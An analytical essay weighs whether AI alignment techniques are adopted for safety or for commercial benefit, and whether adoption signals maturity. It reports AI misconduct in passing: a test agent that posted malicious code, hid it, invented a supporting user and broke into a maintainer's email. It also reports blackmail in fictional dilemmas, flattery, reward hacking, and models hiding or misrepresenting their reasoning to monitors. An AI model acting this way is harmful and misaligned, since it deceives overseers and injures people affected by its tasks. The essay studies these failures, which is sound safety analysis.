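A performance tax is a loss of ability. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing a model needs, when answering, to make up the loss. If a safer model matches the old one only by writing two answers to every question and keeping the better one, it needs twice the computing, a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times as much, a tax of 30%. (Leike gives 40% for this case, which counts all four answers as extra instead of three.)

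A development tax is the labour, computing and human feedback that go into the technique. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. Most of this tax doesn't depend on the model's size, so the percentage could fall as models become more expensive.

A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between a finished pre-trained model and a sufficiently aligned one. OpenAI needed about nine months for GPT-3, then about three once it could reuse its data and code. Leike warned that this speedup would not carry over to models whose work people struggle to judge, because those models will need new methods.

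An alignment tax can also be negative. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size, which were hard to steer. But Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because API customers can easily switch suppliers. OpenAI launched its image generator, DALL·E 2, with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, and both rivals became more widely used. Leike acknowledges that the products also differed in other ways.

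OpenAI had made the same point in its January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT. If alignment techniques make models worse at tasks people care about, the company wrote, "they’re less likely to be adopted in practice". This was a prediction about adoption, not an explanation of a particular decision, but OpenAI's researchers acted on it. RLHF had lowered the model's scores on some academic language tests, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing a little of GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement learning. The change roughly preserved the gains in safety and human preference.

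### The dispute over RLHF

Because RLHF made products better, some safety researchers regret that their field developed it. On 25 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano defended his work on the method in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*.

Christiano had expected RLHF to run into trouble eventually, because people cannot always judge the consequences of an action and a model might behave well only until it can overpower its overseers. But before 2017, most of the researchers he spoke to took little interest in these deeper problems because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more ordinary reasons. A working version of RLHF would let researchers study real failures and provide parts for more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems.

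Critics object that work on RLHF also made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. One commenter, who had argued about this with Christiano before, attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly because it started a race between Google and Microsoft.

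Christiano mainly answered that other people would have built RLHF anyway. He believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and that Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 regardless. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and that no lab focused on capabilities had its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow is a partial counterexample, but DeepMind had ties to the earlier RLHF research, so Sparrow doesn't show that an unconnected company would have built an RLHF system by then.

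Christiano also thought that RLHF had contributed less than people assumed. In his view, supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and ChatGPT attracted so much attention mainly because it was easy to use and the public had not realised how good language models had become. The critic's counterexample was Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023, which behaved aggressively towards users. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter blamed poor training data, noting that other models without RLHF did not share some of Sydney's faults.

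The InstructGPT results partly support each side, since supervised training alone had already beaten GPT-3, but adding reinforcement learning improved the model further.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the size of the effect than it first appeared. The critic compared the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200–500 billion a year, which makes it 2–5% of the total, and Christiano was willing to accept that. Neither had a way to measure the effect on timing, but Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would arrive 1–4 weeks later. The critic estimated 8–16 weeks, arguing that the new money would go more directly towards such systems and that the race might become much worse.

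Another commenter objected that if others would have built RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference for good either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. That is reasonable, but it applies to the harm as well. The net effect then depends on whether safety researchers gained more from having RLHF early than the companies racing to build stronger models did.

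Christiano and the critic both thought companies adopted RLHF because it was valuable to them. Christiano thought companies would have found it without safety researchers, while the critic thought safety researchers had removed an obstacle to selling language models. On either account, companies didn't need evidence that RLHF reduces catastrophic risk.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

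The merit hypothesis is hard to test without a measure of safety that doesn't simply improve as models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks meet that condition. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of abilities such as mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. They put every test on the same scale and found the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models, known as the first principal component. It accounted for 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

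They used Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences in rank add up to 4. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
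|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday ethical considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation, as judged by an AI (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Giving answers that users prefer (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
| Avoiding stereotypes (CrowS-Pairs) | 28.5% |
| Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals (three kinds of attack) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
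| Not repeating the user's opinion back (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so the top four rows are hard to distinguish from tests of capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks have this problem. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena are especially relevant to RLHF because they measure how much people like a model's answers, which is roughly what RLHF trains for. A company can raise both scores by training a larger model.

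Sometimes the problem is the measure's formula, as with the Brier score, a common measure of calibration on which lower is better. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it gives its answers 70% confidence. The Brier score adds the calibration error to a second term that depends on accuracy. If one model always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, and another always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but their second terms are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The more accurate model therefore looks better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

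A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is an improvement whatever the cause. The figures also compare different models, so they don't measure a technique's effect on a single model. OpenAI, for example, compared InstructGPT with a GPT-3 model of the same size, so greater size cannot explain InstructGPT's gains. Ren and colleagues blame safetywashing on the reputations of safety teams, public relations and the search for grants, but did not measure any of these. Their correlations show how a company could mislead people but don't measure how often companies do so.

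Later studies support the distinction between what a model knows and how it behaves. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour followed their capability more closely than their rankings on other tests of the same property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the more capable models tended to do worse. Refusal showed a different pattern, in which models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. They also found that one accuracy score, often the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases, had more in common with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

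Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied about 20 models acting as agents. General-knowledge scores had a correlation of +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting attempts to get around their refusals. The negative correlation weakened to −0.16 when they expanded the set to 40 models, so even its direction is uncertain. Models with similar knowledge scores but different developers often differed in safety, which suggests that developers' choices matter.

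Two other benchmarks also indicate that safe behaviour doesn't come automatically with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports only a weak link between general capability and a model's tendency to choose dangerous actions. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 points lower. Safety techniques are therefore still needed, but independent evidence that they work has to come from tests of behaviour, where scores are harder to improve by training a larger model.

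### What companies choose to study

If business interests shape adoption, they may also shape research. Strauss and colleagues compared research from five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while the universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. High-risk uses and effects after release were the subject of 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI, compared with 6% of the universities' papers.

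That overall gap is small, and the individual topics are more informative. The table shows each topic's share of a group's generative AI papers, with credit for joint papers split between institutions.

| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including made-up facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
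| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Persuasion, addiction and flattery | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Companies devoted twice as large a share of their research to accuracy as universities did, and about a third as large a share to misinformation. Both differences fit the convenience hypothesis, because accuracy benefits every customer, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on people who never bought the product. Companies' neglect of copyright and persuasion fits it less well, since universities neglected these topics just as much.

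Strauss's team attributes the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and to a preoccupation with existential risk. The data can't separate these motives, because a company that feared a catastrophe would also study alignment and test its models before release. The topic counts come from keyword searches of titles and abstracts, so they miss unpublished work and papers that use other words. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, 16% compared with 12%.

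### Running the four techniques through both hypotheses

The evidence for RLHF's modest safety gains came mostly from OpenAI, while the commercial benefit was obvious once ChatGPT succeeded. Meta released a model trained with RLHF eight months later, although convincing results had been public since 2020. No important new evidence about risk appeared in those eight months, so the timing suggests that Meta adopted RLHF more for business reasons than for safety. Meta's adoption is stronger evidence than Anthropic's because Anthropic's founders already knew the method.

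The history of constitution-based training supports both explanations. The method reduced the need for human labels, and DeepSeek seems to have adopted it mainly for quality. But Anthropic changed its training again after finding that its models would sometimes resort to blackmail in fictional dilemmas, a fault few customers would have encountered. Anthropic was responding to a risk, though it had found the evidence itself. This case fits a weaker merit hypothesis, in which developers act on their own evidence, much better than one that requires independent proof.

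Capability testing doesn't improve the product, but it costs little compared with training a frontier model, and it reassures governments and the public. Developers began publishing results before anyone had shown that testing reduced risk, and the law now requires some testing. Four companies later weakened their pledges to pause at dangerous thresholds, as the convenience hypothesis predicts when keeping a promise would hurt the business. But Anthropic accepted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI interrupted internal work on Astra, before either had proof that its model was dangerous. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits both hypotheses, because a model that deceives its users is both a safety risk and a bad product.

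Interpretability-based audits are the hardest practice to explain by business convenience. Customers gain nothing obvious from them, no law requires them, and they need scarce specialists. Reputation could be the motive, since Anthropic presents itself as a careful company and wants to attract researchers who care about safety. But an audit that reports evaluation awareness also gives critics something to quote. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reputations to protect too, yet neither is known to have done an interpretability-based audit.

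The merit hypothesis doesn't explain adoption much better. When Anthropic audited Claude Sonnet 4.5, it had little independent evidence that examining a model's internals makes its release safer, and the later AuditBench results were mixed. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic already employed people who had built the tools and believed in them, so using them cost little extra. DeepMind favoured simple probes over sparse autoencoders after comparing the two directly, as the merit hypothesis predicts, but probes were also cheaper.

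### What a six-week delay costs

Decisions to wait are a better test, because delay has a clear commercial downside and no obvious benefit to customers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pre-training its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, to work on security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is also holding back general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse filters. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

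Anthropic is accepting a delay that no law required, which Leike would call a time-to-deployment tax. The convenience hypothesis can explain this only by Anthropic's concern for its reputation, or by its fear that a badly secured model would hurt its business more later. But the sacrifice may be smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

The effect on the wider race also looks small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios about advanced AI, modelled the six-week training delay in December 2026 and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate doesn't cover the benefit Amodei was aiming for, a better-secured and better-aligned model. The announcement is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but weak evidence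 that one company's restraint can slow the field. It is also still partly a promise, because the six weeks have not yet passed.

### Is commercial value a bad reason?

A defender of the companies could accept most of this and see no problem, because a safe method that also sells will spread without a law or a campaign. An entry on the EA Forum credits Christiano with distinguishing two broad responses to the alignment tax, getting companies to accept it and reducing it. RLHF is a success for the second approach. In the ideal case, which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* calls "No Tax", alignment doesn't reduce performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system.

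Selling capable models may even help safety research, because the revenue can fund studies of those models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* describes the view that some risks, such as deception, appear only in frontier models, and that some safety techniques work only at that scale. But a supporter of this view whom it quotes thinks safety has to progress faster relative to capability than it does now.

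Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property improves as models grow, researchers should spend their time on problems that growth will not solve. Greater capability can make a model more truthful but also more useful to someone building a weapon, so total risk may rise even as many safety scores improve.

The defence is therefore strongest where the customer and the person at risk are the same. Someone who pays for an assistant wants it to follow instructions and get its facts right, so the market rewards methods that achieve this. Most victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease are not customers of the developer whose AI the attacker used, so they can't reward that developer for preventing the harm. Methods that protect them must spread for other reasons, such as a developer's own convictions, fear of liability, or a rule that makes every competitor bear the same cost.

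## Is adoption a fair sign that a technique is mature?

Adoption shows that a company can use a technique at a price it is willing to pay. It is much weaker evidence that the technique will keep working as models improve. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek all train on human feedback. Yet Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, now thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

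### What maturity consists of

Maturity has four parts, and people can check each of them separately:

- **The technique works for its stated purpose.** Someone has compared models with and without it, using a measure that doesn't rise simply because models become more capable.
- **People know how it fails.** Researchers have published the conditions under which it breaks down.
- **Outsiders can reproduce it.** People who didn't invent it get similar results from the published description.
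- **It holds up on stronger models.** The results survive when developers apply it to models more capable than those it was first tested on.

Engineers often rate maturity on a nine-level scale that NASA developed for space hardware and software. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* sets out the evidence a project needs at each level. RLHF's history fits the scale roughly as follows:

| Level | NASA's definition, shortened | Nearest point in RLHF's history |
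|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles reported | 2012: forerunners on simple tasks |
| 3 | Proof of concept | 2017: games and simulated robots |
| 5 | Validation in a relevant environment | 2020: summaries of Reddit posts |
| 7 | Prototype in an operational environment | 2022: InstructGPT, tested on customers' prompts |
| 9 | Proven in successful operation | From November 2022: ChatGPT |

Whether a technique has reached Level 9 depends on what the mission is. ChatGPT was a success if the mission was to build a chatbot that follows instructions, but nobody has documented a success if the mission was to build a model whose aims reliably match its developer's.

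NASA's scale covers the first two parts of maturity fairly well. Most levels require test results that agree with predictions, and software needs thorough debugging to reach level 8. But no level requires an outsider to repeat the work. The scale has a separate rule for stronger versions, which National Academies Press' *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program* illustrates with a reusable rocket. A new engine for the rocket would start over below level 9, even though the rocket had already flown. By the same logic, RLHF's record on 2022 models would not automatically carry over to 2026 models.

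AI also fails in ways the scale was not designed for. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI component could reach level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, whereas mechanical systems typically fail in predictable, repeatable ways. They propose five further requirements: alignment, test evidence that justifies confidence, governance, suitable data, and trained users. They wrote about narrow military systems, such as software that recognises targets. The problem is probably worse for general-purpose models, which receive a far wider range of inputs.

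The two kinds of scale can give very different ratings. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026, *RAIL*) review readiness scales for AI and report case studies in which commercially mature systems at NASA's level 9 scored as low as level 1 once the assessors considered risks specific to AI.

Several of the AI scales, including the one in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), rate a system by its weakest part. A system whose four parts score 9, 9, 9 and 2 is rated 2, even though the average is 7.25. This makes sense for safety, because three strong parts can't make up for a fourth that fails. Vasquez and colleagues also tie each rating to a stated scope, since a technology can be ready for a narrow job while a more general version is still in basic research.

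### The best case for counting adoption

Production use exposes a technique to whatever customers do with the product, whereas researchers choose the tests in their papers. It also costs far more than a citation, because a company that uses RLHF pays for it every time it trains a model. Continued use is better evidence of maturity than first use, because the company has seen the results and decided to keep paying.

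Real users can also expose a fault that every formal test missed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update had done well in automated tests and that the small group of users who tried it had liked it. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the release tested the update on a scale that few research projects could match.

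The episode also shows the limits of this argument. ChatGPT had been publicly available for 29 months by then, and researchers had known about flattery for most of that time, but OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. Trial users had also liked the flattering version. Production use is good at revealing faults that annoy people, but much less so when the faults please them or are ones they cannot see.

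### Practices that spread without evidence

In medicine, adoption has been an unreliable sign that a treatment works. According to a study that Morris and colleagues cite, doctors widely gave lidocaine, a drug that steadies the heartbeat, as a preventive treatment after heart attacks for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. The study also reports that clot-dissolving drugs, which did have good evidence behind them, took six years to become a standard recommendation.

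Two related drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Doctors could easily measure this effect, and they assumed it would prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial later compared the drugs with a placebo and found that they increased deaths. It reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

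Such reversals are fairly common. A 2013 review by Vinay Prasad and colleagues covered ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40%) contradicted it and 138 (38%) supported it. The share of contradicted practices in medicine as a whole is probably lower, because researchers are more likely to test practices they already doubt.

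In software engineering, organisations have adopted techniques before there was much evidence that they worked. The Capability Maturity Model rates how well an organisation manages its software development, and Pfleeger recounts that many companies adopted it well before anyone began to study its effects. Britain's Ministry of Defence required formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check software, for safety-critical systems. It had little evidence of their benefits, and engineers didn't agree on what counted as a formal method. Pfleeger blames market pressure for much of this haste, and judges that early adoption succeeded in some cases and was disastrous in others. Frontier AI developers adopted capability testing under similar pressure, and also ahead of the evidence.

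### A method that sat unused

OpenAI's text watermark shows the opposite error. This kind of watermark uses a secret key to influence which words a model chooses, leaving a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but anyone with the key can detect. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls working out the theory at OpenAI before ChatGPT came out.

By August 2024, OpenAI's tool for detecting ChatGPT text had been ready for about a year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it* (2024). The tool was reportedly 99.9% effective on long enough texts. But nearly a third of ChatGPT users told OpenAI that a detector would discourage them from using ChatGPT, and they could switch to a rival because OpenAI could watermark only its own models.

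OpenAI gave other reasons in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). Anyone could defeat the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and detection might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. These objections are serious, but how much they matter depends on what the watermark is for. Aaronson argued in *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (Axios, 2025) that most students who cheat make little effort, so even a tool that a determined person can evade would catch many of them.

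OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would watermark text after all, about 38 months after a method was reportedly ready, around August 2023. The company may have changed the method in the meantime. The European Union's AI Act now requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents the watermark as a response to that law, but still calls the technology early and significantly limited.

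The published figures support that caution. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, with a target of 1% false alarms, the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 such passages, of which ChatGPT wrote 100. The detector would flag 80 of those and 9 of the 900 human-written ones, so 90% of the flagged passages would be ChatGPT's. If the students who used ChatGPT all changed a quarter of the words, the detector would flag 17 of their passages and the same 9 human-written ones, and the share would fall to 65%.

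OpenAI adopted the watermark because the law changed, although the watermark still had the main weakness OpenAI had described in 2024. Anyone who judged the technique by its adoption would have called it immature in September 2026 and mature a month later.

### RLHF's flaws, then and now

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful early list of RLHF's problems. It divides them into tractable problems, which better versions of RLHF could solve, and fundamental problems, which would need a different method to solve fully. Casper and colleagues admit that the boundary is soft.

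One tractable problem is that people can't always see what matters. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using judgements from people who watched flat images. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked the same as reaching for it. More camera angles would probably have helped.

People also misjudge AI outputs when they have all the information. In a study of AI-written summaries, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors. Since RLHF rewards what people approve of, a model can score well by being convincing instead of correct. Casper and colleagues consider this problem fundamental and expect it to get worse as models take on work that people struggle to judge.

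Comparisons also lose information about how much better one answer is. In an example from the same paper, evaluators always recognise that actions of type A are worth 1. They recognise that type B is worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its value in the other 60% and rate it 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, and a reward model trained on them would score A about 0.4 points higher (ln(0.6/0.4)). Yet B is worth 4 on average, even if it really is worth nothing in the 60% of cases where evaluators rate it 0.

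The paper describes flattery as both a tractable and a fundamental problem, and the GPT-4o episode fits both descriptions. OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Removing the update solved the immediate problem, but any reward based on approval still favours answers that people like to hear. OpenAI later promised to test for flattery and to let problems such as deception block a release, even when users' ratings were good. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is consistent with that promise.

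The other flaw that clearly remains is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Casper's team cited evidence from 2022 that this becomes more likely as models become more capable. Four years later, model developers describe the same trend.

### Warnings from the people who know the methods best

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, alongside the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He opened by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (quoted in Wells (2026), *Driverless*). According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, both men regard RLHF as a temporary fix because it encourages a model to get a high score instead of teaching it to help people. In Field's summary, AI systems are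 learning to game this grading.

Christiano's example came from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the people who maintained the code got in the way, it hid what it had done, invented a user to argue on its behalf, and broke into a maintainer's email.

The example shows how far an agent may go to complete a task, but it doesn't show that human feedback was the cause. Developers also reward models for passing automatic tests, and much of the gaming reported in 2026 involves those tests. The example is evidence against training a capable model with any imperfect grader, not just RLHF.

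Christiano still thinks that improving the graders and fixing reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Nobody can check his forecasts yet, but on RLHF's limits he deserves more weight than most critics, because he is arguing that his own best-known work is not enough. He also said in Toronto that models can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator, which is a problem for capability testing too (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

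Many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have similar doubts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, reports that many staff no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Mills's sources described models that bypass safeguards when cheating earns a higher score, and models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

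The sources are mostly anonymous, and nobody surveyed the staff, so the article doesn't show how common these doubts are. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Neither reply, as Mills reports it, disputes the basic concern. Both companies use RLHF, constitution-based training and capability testing, so some of the people who apply these techniques have doubts even where the techniques are fully adopted.

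### Scoring the four techniques

For each technique, the table rates the evidence for each part of maturity. "Strong" means people outside the inventing company have confirmed it, "partial" means the evidence is mixed or comes mainly from developers, and "weak" means there is little evidence or much of it is unfavourable. The ratings are judgements, and a reasonable person could move several of them by one step.

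| | RLHF | Constitution-based training | Capability testing | Interpretability-based audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works for its stated purpose | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| People know how it fails | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Outsiders can reproduce it | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Holds up on stronger models | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Developers known to use it, out of six | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

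RLHF's first rating is for making models follow instructions and give answers people prefer. It would be rated weak if the goal were to give a model the right aims. Its last rating reflects that a model's work gets harder to judge as the model gets stronger, although RLHF still makes stronger models pleasant to use.

Constitution-based training reduced misconduct in Anthropic's own experiments, but mostly on small and mid-sized models. Google DeepMind and DeepSeek used versions of Anthropic's 2022 method, but nobody outside Anthropic is known to have reproduced the methods the company published in 2026.

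Capability testing gets the best rating for stronger models because harder tests identified Astra's dangerous skills. The rating is still only "partial" because models can now recognise tests, which makes a low score less reassuring. Outsiders can run many of the tests, but they need a developer's permission to use a version without safeguards.

Anthropic's audits have a mixed record. The first detected the effect of test awareness on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a later check missed Claude Mythos Preview's worst behaviour. Outside researchers have tried similar tools on open models, but nobody has repeated an audit of a frontier model.

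Adoption closely matches the third row, which is almost inevitable because a second company that uses a technique has usually reproduced it. Wide use also gives people more chances to discover failures. But adoption is a poor guide to the fourth row. If each technique is rated by its weakest part, capability testing scores higher than RLHF, even though more developers use RLHF.

### Better markers

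Use by a developer that had no part in the research and doesn't employ the people who did it is better evidence that a technique is mature than use by its inventor. Meta's use of RLHF comes close to meeting this standard, but Meta also had a business reason to adopt it. Outside adoption is therefore most informative for techniques that customers don't notice. If Meta or DeepSeek began to audit its models' internals before release, that would be better evidence for audits than another year of use at Anthropic.

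Outside replication tests the published description as well as the technique. Outsiders need a model they can train or examine and enough detail to copy the method. A failed replication, if published, is also useful because it may show that the original result depended on unpublished skill or on one company's models.

Planted faults give auditors a known right answer, which ordinary use can't. If an audit of a real model finds nothing, the model may be safe or the audit may have missed the problem. Researchers can count the misses if they first plant a hidden objective, as Anthropic did in 2025. Even with no misses in 10 trials, an auditor could still have a true miss rate of 26%, because an auditor with that rate would find all 10 faults about 5% of the time (0.74^10). To rule out a miss rate above 5% with the same confidence, the auditor would have to find 59 out of 59. That result would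 still apply only to faults like the planted ones, and faults that arise naturally in training may be harder to find.

A record of decisions changed by a technique's results shows that people act on them. Capability tests have such a record for model releases, but interpretability-based audits do not yet. The record doesn't show whether the results are accurate, since a bad test can also delay a good model. It would be more informative if companies also recorded the warnings they overruled. OpenAI did this once, after the GPT-4o update, when it reported that some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had released it anyway because users in the trial liked it.
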